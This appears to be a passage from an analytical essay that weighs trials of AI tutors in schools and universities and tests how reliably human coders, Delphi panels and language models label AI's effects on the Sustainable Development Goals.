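*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports one of the most favourable results, from a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, pupils in half of the classes were to spend two of their four weekly lessons working in pairs with Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini model that mostly asks questions instead of giving answers. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. The classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others (95%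 confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Ghahramani (2026) announced the result for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*.

This is good evidence that something worked in a trial, but not that Gemini alone did. The other classes kept their usual lessons, so the trial compared ordinary teaching with a package of Gemini, tablets or computers, work in pairs and a new lesson format. Google and Fab AI describe the package as "not a technological fix" and consider the teachers' part essential.

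Pupils who were already good at mathematics also gained more, by 0.195 SD for each SD of prior skill. If an average pupil gained 0.26 SD, a pupil who started one SD below average gained about 0.06 SD, and one who started one SD above gained about 0.45 SD.

Target 4.1 calls for all children to complete an equitable education. In Sierra Leone, fewer than two-thirds of students finish junior secondary school. A tutor in a seventh-grade classroom cannot help children who have already left school, and an eight-week trial is too short to show whether more of the remaining students will stay. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the tutor makes Sierra Leone more likely to meet the target.

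In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) come closer to testing a tutor at scale. Over two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, they randomly assigned whole grades to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades had their usual remedial teaching, which included mathematics software without a conversational tutor. Assignment to the programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

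Earlier research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor had found similar gains per hour of practice. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that "nothing in the achievement data requires the AI tutor to explain it". Pupils' limited use of the tutor may explain why. In the second year, 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

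The programme cost about $15 per pupil per year, so even a small gain may be good value. It is much less clear that AI caused the gain. The same researchers, with two others, examined the tutor's own contribution in a companion experiment, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026). AI help after a mistake made pupils more likely to get the next attempt right, but the gains on a later test were only marginally significant. The most encouraging of these gains came when the tutor was part of a routine in which pupils practised a skill until they mastered it.

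The choice of number matters even within one trial. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the platform's founder, prefers to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14 SD. This figure also comes from Oreopoulos and Low, who estimate it as the effect of a full year of participation in the second year. It is a fair guide to what a pupil who stays in the programme might gain. The lower figures are a better guide to what a school district will get by assigning pupils to the programme, because many pupils leave remedial lessons during the year.

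*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the University of Maryland with 2,379 students taught by 30 instructors, half of whom were randomly assigned to add an AI study assistant to their courses. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o and course materials that the instructor selected. Compared with other sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation in online course activities by 0.90 SD. The estimated fall in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for others.

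These effects are large, but Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that just 15% of the students in the study used the assistant, and that the university is holding off on a wider release. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that we should expect almost no effect from so little use, and that the result lacks "face validity". Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students towards an answer instead of supplying it.

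A rough calculation supports Bartanen's doubts. Across all courses, Liu and colleagues estimate that grades fell by 0.29 SD, though this estimate is less certain than the one for matching sections. If the whole fall came from the 15% of students who used the assistant, their grades would have had to drop by about 1.9 SD on average, enough to move an average student to roughly the 3rd percentile. A few sessions with a chatbot are very unlikely to do that. Either access changed the courses in some other way, such as how instructors taught, or the 15 instructors with the assistant differed from the other 15 by chance.

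A larger university trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. Instructors designed their own AI tools, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to start using them immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 SD in the class-level analysis and 0.32 SD in the student-level analysis.

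Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design the tools. This is plausible, but they did not test it, because no class in their trial received a standard tool for comparison. The Maryland instructors also had some control, since they could choose the materials and the mode. The trial also cannot show which of the 33 types of tools worked. These ranged from exam practice to role-play with simulated business partners.

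On average, the published experiments favour AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the mean effect across 14 other studies at 0.19 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a typical positive result, a gain of 0.23 SD among 334 university students preparing for an exam. An "enabled" label for education would agree with this average but hide how much the results depend on how a school introduces the tutor, whether pupils use it and how strong they were to begin with.

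Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied a mathematics tutor in Arizona schools. Pupils who practised more with it scored higher, though perhaps only because they were more motivated. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), Liu wanted to release the two studies together to show that AI in education is neither "all good" nor "all bad".

Little of this would show up in a target-by-target count. Under the one-study rule, the Sierra Leone trial is enough to mark target 4.1 as helped, and the Maryland trial to mark target 4.3, on access to good-quality higher education, as hindered. But Goal 4 already had all ten of its "helped" labels in 2020, before any of these tutors existed, so favourable trials could not have raised that total, and unfavourable ones could have added at most the three missing "hindered" labels.

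## Do independent coders give the same answers?

Vinuesa and colleagues published only the marks they agreed on after discussion. The best evidence on whether other coders would mark the same targets therefore comes from similar tasks in which people or programs worked separately.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that two coders label in the same way:

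*A*ₒ = items with the same label ÷ all items

Percent agreement overstates reliability when coders use one label most of the time. Suppose two coders each mark 134 of the 169 targets as enabled, but choose them at random. Each coder marks any given target with a probability of 134/169, or 0.793. Both mark it with a probability of 0.793² = 0.629, and both leave it unmarked with a probability of 0.207² = 0.043, so they would agree on about 67% of the targets by chance.

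Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *A*ₑ)

Here *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. If the two coders agree on 80% of the targets and would agree on 67% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.67) ÷ (1 − 0.67), or about 0.39. The table shows one way this could happen.

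| | Second coder: enabled | Second coder: not enabled | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First coder: enabled | 117 | 17 | 134 |
| First coder: not enabled | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| Total | 134 | 35 | 169 |

Both coders would report that AI helps with 134 of the 169 targets, but they often disagree about where it doesn't help. Of the 35 targets that the first coder left unmarked, the second left only 18 unmarked. They would have to agree on about 158 of the 169 targets to reach a kappa of 0.80.

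The same 80% agreement gives a different kappa for the harms. If each coder marks 59 targets as inhibited, chance agreement is about 55% and kappa is 0.56.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, alpha is also about 0.39. Its advantage is that it works with any number of coders, allows for missing labels and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. On Nilsson's seven-point scale, for instance, a researcher could weight each disagreement by the square of the difference. A dispute between +3 and −3 would then count 36 times as much as one between +3 and +2. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of these measures, warns that different weights produce different values of alpha from the same labels,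 which makes alpha harder to interpret.

Kappa and alpha also treat coders' general leanings differently. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each coder's own labels, while alpha pools everyone's labels. If one coder is an optimist about technology and the other a sceptic, their disagreement therefore lowers kappa less than it lowers alpha. For this reason, Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha, or a similar measure, for testing whether other people could reproduce a set of labels, although the two values are usually close.

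Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha, suggested in 1980 that alpha values above 0.80 show good reliability and that values between 0.67 and 0.80 allow only tentative conclusions. By 2004 he called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Many medical researchers accept values above 0.4, while one textbook on content analysis (the systematic coding of texts) concluded that only 0.90 would satisfy everybody. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". The two coders in the example, at 0.39, would fall short of all these thresholds.

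Kappa can be low when one label is very common, even if coders agree on most items. If 95% of the items belong in one category, chance agreement is 90.5%, so two coders who agree on 90% of items will have a negative kappa even if most of their labels are correct. Some critics object that this is unfair to coders. Artstein and Poesio accept it because they think reliable coders have to be able to tell the categories apart, and coders who give nearly everything the common label haven't shown that they can.

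Much of the 2020 table is skewed in this way. The team marked 25 of the 27 environmental targets as helped. Two coders who each picked 25 targets at random to mark as helped would agree on 86% of the 27, on average. The team also marked all ten education targets as helped. A second coder who did the same would agree perfectly, but kappa would be undefined (zero divided by zero). The agreement might come from careful reading or from a habit of marking targets as helped.

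High agreement would not prove that the count was valid, because coders can make the same mistake. For example, two engineers might independently decide that a satellite map of poverty "enables" the end of poverty.

### Agreement before and after discussion

To test whether a coding can be reproduced, Krippendorff requires at least three coders, chosen by stated criteria, who work separately and follow written instructions that the researchers fixed in advance. According to Artstein and Poesio, researchers can't use data for this test if the coders discussed their labels or settled them by majority vote. They add that long-term collaborators are a poor choice, since their agreement may come from knowing what the research is for.

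The main problem with discussion is that the coders' first judgements are lost. Two teams might both report that AI helps a target. In one, all three people might have decided this separately, while in the other, two might have seen no effect and given way to the third after half an hour.

When two coders change their answers to match a third's after discussion, they may have heard a better argument, which improves the result. But they may also have deferred because the third coder was their head of department. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, has a similar effect. A reviewer who receives a target already marked "helped", with a reference attached, needs a reason to change it, but might never have thought of the link if the cell had been empty.

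Reviewers in the 2020 study started from the contributors' marks. In the Swedish matrix, the four authors divided the cells among themselves, so each score began as one person's view. *Towards understanding interactions between Sustainable Development Goals* (Scharlemann, Brock and colleagues, 2020) used a similar process. A core group of authors scored 240 interactions between pairs of Goals, and the other authors and an advisory board then reviewed the scores.

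Figures from Total Official Support for Sustainable Development (TOSSD), a reporting system for development finance, suggest how much it matters whether people see a label first. *Methodology of the SDG artificial intelligence tool and main findings* (Del Gallo, 2023) describes a program that reads an aid project's description and suggests SDG targets for it. The TOSSD secretariat trained the program on about 110,000 projects that human reporters had labelled, then compared its suggestions for new projects with the reporters' choices.

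For Goals, 76% of the program's suggestions matched the reporters' choices, and the program found 53% of the Goals the reporters had chosen. For targets, the figures were 60% and 47%. When the secretariat's staff instead judged whether the suggestions were reasonable, they put the accuracy at 82%.

The three comparisons cover different sets of files, and part of the difference is legitimate. Several targets can fit one project, so a suggestion may be sensible even if the reporter chose a different one. But the staff were judging an answer they had already seen, from a tool their own office had built, which is close to the position of a reviewer in a target-by-target assessment. The fall from Goals to targets is also a bad sign for such assessments, because all their labels are targets.

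### The Delphi method

The Delphi method collects expert opinion and tries to keep the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. Organisers question the experts separately, summarise the answers without names and send the summary back with another round of questions. Participants don't know who the others are, so a junior researcher can disagree with a famous professor without realising it, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

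Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, invited 231 experts to say, over three rounds, which ethical problems of AI were most pressing and what to do about them. In the first round, 41 experts gave usable answers to open questions. In the second, 26 experts rated each listed problem and each of 52 possible remedies from 1 to 5. In the third, 43 considered the 15 highest-scoring remedies and chose the three that most needed immediate action.

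The experts did not reach the consensus the researchers had hoped for. They recognised much the same problems but disagreed about the remedies and, when they chose the same remedy, about who should carry it out. Many of the average scores in the second round were less than 0.15 points apart, so the team could not rank the items definitively. Broad ideas such as education and investigative journalism scored near the top, while new legislation did not.

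I would expect ten people in a room, with a paper to finish, to have produced a list of priorities anyway.

 

The published disagreement is more informative than such a list, because it tells policymakers that the experts have not settled the question.

Only the first round of a Delphi study is independent, since the summaries can pull later answers towards the middle of the group. The panel in this study also changed between rounds, and at least 17 of the 43 people in the last round had not given usable answers in the round before. The team collected no personal data, so it probably could not tell whether anyone had changed their mind.

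### Fourteen teams and seven projects

A larger exercise with the seven-point scale involved seven land-use research projects funded by the Swiss Programme for Research on Global Issues for Development. The projects had 14 sites in ten countries in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia. Between August 2019 and May 2020, a team of three experts for each site spent six to eight hours rating how the project's main objective and the SDG targets affected each other.

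The teams gave 3,840 ratings. Of these, 2,065 (54%) were neutral, about 1,730 (45%) were positive and 46 (1.2%) were negative (trade-offs). No team gave the lowest score, "cancelling".

The method favoured finding more good than harm, although good projects might well have that result anyway. Most of the experts were researchers in the projects they rated, and others were students or project partners. A member of the project team chose the experts and led each workshop. The teams also imagined a landscape with room for every measure. The organisers acknowledge that on real land a farm and a protected forest may compete for the same space, which could turn some of the positive ratings into trade-offs.

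Ratings varied a good deal between sites, even within one project. They tended to vary more when a project's sites were on different continents, as with one project in Colombia, Cameroon and Indonesia. The Indonesian team was the only one of the 14 to rate any gender equality targets as inseparable from its project's objective. It explained that the project included work on the participation of women and minorities.

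The organisers take this variation as a sign that local conditions matter, and they are probably right to some extent. But each site had only one team, so the ratings can't separate the place from the people:

rating = real effect at the site + leanings of the team + error

If the team in Indonesia gives a target +3 and the team in Colombia gives it 0, the project may work differently in the two countries, or the Indonesian team may be more generous. To tell which, the organisers would have needed two teams to rate the same site separately. They also recorded only one joint rating per team, so nobody can check whether the three members agreed at first.

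The team in Baringo, Kenya, rated its project as working against target 15.3, on degraded land, because the project removes an invasive shrub that people had introduced to halt desertification. The organisers found this argument "not fully convincing", since the project also restores grassland and plants native trees. Only one team rated the project, so the organisers could not tell whether its opinion was unusual.

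### People labelling short texts

More direct evidence on agreement comes from work on short texts. The OSDG community dataset contains more than 40,000 excerpts from reports, policy documents and abstracts, which over a thousand volunteers in more than 110 countries have matched to Goals. In *Polarity Detection of Sustainable Development Goals in News Text*, Cadeddu, Chessa and colleagues (2025) took a sample of these excerpts and asked the harder question of whether each text describes progress towards the Goal, movement away from it, or neither. This is close to the choice between enabler, inhibitor and no mark.

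Six coders worked in two groups of three. The three members of each group labelled the same 48 texts, which gives three pairs of coders per group.

| Pair | Percent agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1, coders 1 and 2 | 78% | 0.60 |
| Group 1, coders 2 and 3 | 58% | 0.38 |
| Group 1, coders 3 and 1 | 68% | 0.53 |
| Group 2, coders 4 and 5 | 85% | 0.55 |
| Group 2, coders 5 and 6 | 96% | 0.69 |
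| Group 2, coders 6 and 4 | 88% | 0.57 |

No pair of coders reached a kappa of 0.80, and only one pair exceeded 0.67. That pair agreed on 96% of the texts, but their kappa of 0.69 implies that they would have agreed on roughly 87% by chance. Coders 1 and 2 agreed on far fewer texts than coders 6 and 4 but had a slightly higher kappa, because their labels were more evenly spread. All three coders in a group gave the same label to 59 of the 96 shared texts.

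With only 48 texts per pair, these values are rough. Still, the coders had an easier job than someone assessing a technology target by target. They read excerpts of about 90 words and already knew which Goal to consider, whereas an assessor has to find the relevant literature, choose among 169 targets and decide whether a laboratory result counts. Agreement between assessors could well be lower, although clear instructions and expert knowledge might partly offset the added difficulty.

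### Automatic labels before language models

A program with fixed rules is reliable in the sense that it gives the same answer to the same text every time, but somebody still has to choose the program. *Using novel data and ensemble models to improve automated labeling* (Wulff, Meier and Mata, 2023) compared seven systems for matching texts to Goals, most of them keyword-based, against human labels for titles, abstracts and news articles.

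The systems differed more in strictness than in accuracy. Strict ones did better on news articles, where most of the possible labels were wrong, and lenient ones did better on titles and abstracts, where most were right. The systems also favoured different Goals. The one from the publisher Elsevier assigned 26% of its labels to health on average, compared with 13% for the human experts, so a university that wanted to look strong on health could have chosen that system.

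Wulff and colleagues then tried the systems on texts unrelated to the SDGs, including 82,245 cooking recipes, 42,656 reviews of Disneyland and strings of random words. Every system found Goals in every type of text. They found almost none in random texts of ten words, but in random texts of 10,000 words the average ranged from 1.7 to 9 Goals per text, because a longer text is more likely to contain a keyword by chance. The one-study rule has the same weakness when the number of papers grows.

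Wulff and colleagues trained a program on the output of six of the systems and the length of the text. On average, it was more accurate than any single system, and it gave few false labels.

### Language models as coders

Language models can follow written instructions, so researchers can give them the same codebook (the rules for assigning labels) that human coders use. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) reports the most favourable test so far. The three researchers took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. They coded the texts themselves without discussing them, and gave the same instructions to 13 language models and 165 online workers.

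Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The online workers did much worse. People and models tended to disagree about the same texts, which suggests that those texts or the rules were ambiguous. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose both among humans and between humans and capable models.

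This is good news for anyone who wants to code thousands of papers, but if human coders only reach a kappa of 0.4 on a task, a model that matches them is still unreliable. The result on clearer codebooks is probably more useful here. If one coder takes "enables" to mean that a prototype exists and another looks for a measured improvement in an indicator, they will disagree however carefully they read.

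Models did worse at judging whether a text described progress or regression. Cadeddu and colleagues had five small open models label 5,824 texts, and all five gave the same label to only 774 (13%). Three other models, tested without extra training, matched the human labels about 60% of the time. The best of these, Microsoft's Phi-4, labeled half of the 219 neutral texts positive and about a fifth negative. In a target-by-target assessment, such errors would make irrelevant papers count as evidence of benefits.

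Extra training reduced that bias but created another. The best retrained model labeled only 61 of the neutral texts as positive, but it also labeled 66 of the 137 negative texts as neutral, so a count based on its labels would have missed nearly half of the reported setbacks. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than any of these and may well do better.

Mostly accurate labels can still lead to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 language models to repeat 37 coding tasks from published social science. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the models' labels and the human labels gave different results in a test of statistical significance.

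Even the best models that Baumann and colleagues tested led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models did so for about half. Results close to the threshold for significance were the most likely to be wrong. By choosing among the models and a handful of prompts, a dishonest researcher could produce a false effect for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and could reverse the direction of a real effect in 68% of cases.

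These findings are compatible with those of Nakamura and colleagues, who used newer models and measured agreement on individual texts. A comparison between two groups can depend on a few percentage points, so a small number of errors can change the answer if they fall mostly on one side.

Evidence on how much the choice of prompt matters is mixed. Baumann and colleagues found that it explained less than 1% of the variation in risk across their tasks. But *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that rearranging the clauses of one prompt, without changing its meaning, moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings. Replacing words with synonyms made little difference. Perhaps no style of prompt is better in general, although the exact wording can matter a great deal in a particular task.

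The choice of model matters more consistently. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) used multiverse analysis, which repeats a study with many reasonable combinations of methods, and found that switching language models could change the estimates. Larger models were not reliably better in that analysis, although they were better on average in the tests by Baumann and colleagues.

The closest test to a technology assessment is *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026), a survey of nearly 50,000 robotics papers. As a check, four models labeled 500 of the papers using identical prompts. One model labeled 2% of them (about 10 papers) as having an explicit sustainability motive, while another labeled 15% (about 75). The models agreed best on whether a paper was "aligned" with at least one Goal, but all four applied that label to almost every paper, so it distinguished least between them.

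The team also ran one model, DeepSeek-V3, 200 times on a paper about placing sensors to monitor forests. The model consistently matched the paper to four targets on climate and ecosystems, but matched it to target 13.2, on including climate measures in national policy, in only about half of the runs. In one run, it matched the paper to two targets on cities, on the grounds that a forest is "a type of human settlement/natural community".

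The survey calls this "semantic flexibility" rather than an error. That is too generous, because a forest is not a human settlement, and under the one-study rule a single wrong label is enough to mark a target. If a model wrongly links a paper to a given target once in 200 attempts, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false link in 500 papers is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%.

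## Do separate assessments of similar technologies agree?

As of late 2026, no second team appears to have repeated the 2020 AI assessment under the same instructions. The closest substitutes are assessments of a similar technology, or assessments of AI that used another method.

Guenat, Purnell and colleagues (2022), in *Meeting sustainable development goals via robotics and autonomous systems*, asked 102 experts about robots and the Goals. Haidegger, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Robotics*, adapted the AI study's method to robots. For AI, Ametepey, Aigbavboa and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI in Sdg Implementation*, ran a Delphi study, and Nahar (2024) built a simulation.

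| Assessment | Technology | Coders | Evidence rule | Scale | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vinuesa and colleagues | AI software | 10 co-authors | One published study per mark | Two labels, with weights from 1 to 0.25 | 79% helped and 35% hindered; weighted, 71% and 23% |
| Haidegger and colleagues | Physical robots | 9 co-authors | Experts' claims, then at least one source for each | Grades worth 3, 2, 1 or 0 | Weighted, 46% enabled and 19% inhibited |
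| Guenat and colleagues | Robots and autonomous systems | 102 experts | Experts' own judgement | Agreement that robots will help or harm | No Goal mainly harmed |
| Ametepey and colleagues | AI | 12 experts | Experts' own judgement | 1 (very harmful) to 10 (very helpful) | Average of 7.88 |
| Nahar | Innovation based on AI | A computer model | Links built into the model | Forecast change in outcomes | Gains on Goals 1, 3 and 5, little on 12, 14 and 15 |

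The 79% for AI and the 46% for robots are in different units, so they don't show that AI helps nearly twice as many targets.

### The robotics assessment

The AI study covered only software, while Haidegger and colleagues assessed physical machines that sense, process information and act, such as surgical robots, drones and exoskeletons (powered wearable frames). Their nine experts all had roles in robotics research and development, and all became co-authors.

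Eight researchers, working in pairs, began by listing possible effects of robots on each target, accepting anecdotes and their own expert knowledge as evidence. They summarised the effects for each Goal and then searched the literature until every claimed effect had at least one source, which gave them 319 references. They corrected some claims in the process. Still, people who look for a source for a claim they have already made will often find one, especially if one source is enough.

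Three researchers then separately graded each effect from A to D and met to agree on the final grades. Next, three researchers separately chose the effects relevant to each target. Each researcher gave the target the grade of its most significant effect, but could lower that grade if the link was only indirect. The team averaged the three results.

This is an improvement on the AI study because people twice made independent judgements before the team combined them. But the article reports no agreement statistic for either stage. The averages don't show disagreement either, since scores of 3, 2 and 1 have the same average as three scores of 2. Haidegger and colleagues argue that double revision by pairs of researchers "largely mitigated" the subjectivity of the grading, a claim they had the separate ratings to test.

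Haidegger and colleagues calculated robotics' scores of 46% for enabling and 19% for inhibiting by dividing the sum of the grades by the highest possible sum. They describe the scores as the percentages of targets that robotics enables and inhibits, but robotics would score 46% if 69 of every 100 targets had type B evidence and the other 31 had none. The fair comparison is therefore with AI's weighted scores of 71% and 23%.

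### The effect of the scale

Even the weighted scores are not quite comparable, because the two teams gave the same letters different values. Suppose that four targets have one reference each, of types A, B, C and D:

AI study: (1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 4 = 62.5%

Robotics study: (3 + 2 + 1 + 0) ÷ 12 = 50%

The same evidence scores 12.5 points lower on the robotics study's scale than on the AI study's. The scales differ most on type D evidence, speculative work, which earns a quarter of a point in the AI study and nothing in the robotics study. The unweighted share would be 100%, since all four targets have a reference.

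The published AI results contain enough information to convert them to the robotics scale:

score on the robotics scale = (4 × weighted share − unweighted share) ÷ 3

This gives (4 × 71 − 79) ÷ 3, or about 68%, for help and (4 × 23 − 35) ÷ 3, or about 19%, for harm. On the same scale, AI and robots have the same score for harm, but AI scores 22 points higher for help.

The robotics team also left out Goal 17, on partnership, because robots affect it less directly. This omission can't explain why AI was rated as helping a larger share of targets than robots. Even if that share included all 19 of Goal 17's targets, removing them would leave it at about 64%. The similarity on harm is less certain, because AI's share of harmed targets without Goal 17 could be anywhere from about 13% to 21%.

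The match also hides a difference between groups of Goals. The AI figures in this table are converted to the robotics scale.

| Group | Help, AI | Help, robots | Harm, AI | Harm, robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society | 75% | 47% | 21% | 18% |
| Economy | 50% | 42% | 20% | 18% |
| Environment | 82% | 53% | 6% | 20% |

Both assessments rank the environment highest for benefits and the economy lowest, but robots score more than three times as high as AI for environmental harm. Some of this difference is probably real, because robots contain rare-earth metals and end up as electronic waste, and Haidegger and colleagues note that they can also make offshore oil and gas more attractive. Some of it may come from the method, because a team that lists harms before it searches the literature will look for sources that a general search might miss. The teams also grouped the goals slightly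 differently, as the robotics team counted water (Goal 6) under the environment and the AI team counted it under society.

The two studies define their grades differently, and no conversion can correct for that. In the AI study, type A means sophisticated tools and data with results that could generalise. In the robotics study, it means robots that are on the market and in use, while robots under development are type C. The satellite map of poverty, which has been tested but is not yet in use, would probably earn AI a full point, whereas a robot at the same stage would earn a third of a point.

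This rule could account for the whole gap. If a third of all targets dropped from A to C, the total score would fall by 22 points. Many of the AI study's favourable references were also prototypes or laboratory tests, so a drop of that size is plausible. But robots may also be further from widespread use than AI. Haidegger and colleagues point out that turning a prototype robot into a successful product typically takes years and millions of dollars.

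### What 102 experts thought of robots

Guenat and colleagues ran a horizon scan, which looks for emerging opportunities and threats. They contacted 1,078 people directly and found others through mailing lists, social media and participants' own contacts. The 102 respondents worked in 23 countries, and 43% of them worked in low- and middle-income countries. Each respondent chose up to three Goals that matched their expertise, then rated whether robots would help each target under those Goals and whether robots would harm it. Later, 44 of the respondents wrote group summaries and discussed how the Goals affect one another.

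The respondents did not think robots would mainly harm any Goal. For seven Goals, more than 75% expected only benefits. For the other ten, respondents identified trade-offs. The 102 respondents gave only 144 sets of answers, or about eight per Goal, so one person could move a typical Goal's percentage by 12 points.

The survey reports shares of respondents and the robotics assessment reports shares of a maximum score, so their percentages can't be compared directly, although their reasons can.

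| Goal | Robotics assessment | Survey of experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, hunger | Higher farm output, but more monoculture | Robots take over farm work, but favour simplified landscapes with less wildlife |
| 5, gender equality | Less housework, but exoskeletons that don't suit women's bodies | Less unsafe, low-paid farm work for women, though effects are hard to predict |
| 6, water and sanitation | Robots inspect pipes and clean toilets | Robots monitor water quality, but women avoided high-tech public toilets in an Indian city |
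| 10, inequality | Prostheses aid inclusion, but owners gain and low-skilled workers lose | Automation mostly benefits the wealthy, though effects are hard to predict |
| 15, life on land | Robots can detect poachers or help them | Better access may aid exploitation as much as conservation |
| 16, peace and institutions | Robots clear mines, but cheap drones become weapons | Social and political programmes may be a better use of the money |

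The two sources largely agree on what robots might do, and both treat inequality as a major danger. The papers share no authors, which makes this agreement more informative. But they agree about possible mechanisms, most of which a thoughtful person could list without any special data, so their agreement does not show that 46% is the right score.

Twenty-seven percent of survey respondents also worried that spending on robots would divert money from simpler methods that already work, a type of harm that the robotics assessment has no way to record. The Indian toilets, for example, were badly placed, and women feared that the automatic doors would trap them inside. A coder who asks only whether a robot can help with sanitation will not notice that the same money could have paid for ordinary toilets that people would use.

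Neither group had much expertise in the social Goals. No survey respondent claimed expertise both in robots and in Goals 1, 5, 10, 16 or 17, whose subjects include poverty, equality and justice. Guenat and colleagues suggest that this lack of contact between engineers and social scientists may explain why respondents found the effects on equality so hard to predict.

### Second opinions on AI

A claim about a statistic is easier to verify than a claim about a target, but the indicator-level paper by Gupta and colleagues can't serve as an independent check on the AI study's figure of 134. It summarises a panel discussion, with an emphasis on transport, and comes largely from the same authors.

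For the Delphi study, Ametepey and colleagues invited 32 people to a new panel, and 12 completed both rounds. Most had at least six years of experience in sustainability, and three specialised in AI. They rated AI's effect on all 17 Goals and 169 targets. The figures below come from the February 2024 preprint; the journal version, *The Impact of AI in Sustainable Development Goal Implementation* (2024), appeared in May.

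The panel's final average rating was 7.88 out of 10, which Ametepey and colleagues also give as 78.8% and describe as in line with the AI study's 79%. The similarity is a coincidence, because the AI study's figure is the share of targets helped rather than an average rating. If the panel had rated every target exactly 7.88, the share of targets helped would have been 100%.

A better comparison uses the study's own bands, in which average scores of 6 or more are positive, scores from 5 to 5.99 are neutral and lower scores are negative. The following counts show how many published target scores fall into each band.

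| Band | Round one | Round two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 128 (76%) | 138 (82%) |
| Neutral | 16 | 31 |
| Negative | 25 | 0 |

These shares are close to the AI study's 79%, one above and one below, but the panel's two rounds rated many individual targets differently. Between the rounds, 30 targets under Goals 16 and 17 dropped from positive to neutral, while 40 targets under the other Goals rose to positive. The positive total therefore rose by only ten, although 70 of the 169 targets changed status. Kappa between the two rounds is about −0.23, which means the panel agreed with its earlier answers less often than chance would predict.

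Participants in a Delphi study revise their scores between rounds, but here the group's averages also changed a lot. Goal 16, on peace and institutions, fell from 8.00, among the highest scores in round one, to 5.45, the lowest in round two. The last of the seven poverty targets rose from 2.92, or "highly negative", to 7.00.

Errors in the tables may explain some of this. In round one, Goals 10 and 11 have the same average scores for all ten of their targets, in the same order. For example, income growth for the poorest 40% (target 10.1) and access to housing (target 11.1) both score 8.00. The first ten targets of Goals 3 and 4, on health and education, also have matching averages. Twelve people who judged each target on its merits would almost never produce this pattern. In round two, the average for climate action is 8.82 with a standard deviation of 0.01, which means that all 12 experts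 gave scores within a few hundredths of a point of each other.

The Delphi scores are therefore poor evidence about any particular target, even though the total came out near 80% in both rounds.

### The simulation and the environment

Nahar used a very different method, a system dynamics model, which represents a society as a set of quantities that influence one another, such as income, health and schooling, and calculates how they change over time. Wait and Panda (2024), in *Sustainable development in the age of AI*, report that the simulation covered 22 countries over nine years. It predicted that AI would significantly reduce poverty and improve health and gender equality. It also predicted that current efforts would bring no meaningful improvement in most countries on Goals 12, 14 and 15, which cover responsible consumption, oceans and life on land.

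In the AI study, the environment group had the largest share of targets marked as helped, at 25 of 27. Only five of the 27 belong to climate action, so the 25 must include at least 20 of the 22 targets on oceans and land. The Delphi panel also rated the oceans and land Goals close to 9 out of 10.

Both the count and the forecast could be right, because the AI study looked for published uses and the simulation estimated outcomes. If so, the 93% is a poor predictor of AI's likely effect on the environment by 2030.

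The simulation is also limited because it can only show effects along the links its author built in. A model with a strong link from innovation to income and a weak one from innovation to fish stocks will forecast more progress on poverty than on oceans. The simulation's forecast for Goals 14 and 15 does agree with Sætra's theoretical ranking, which put AI's effects on both among the minor ones.

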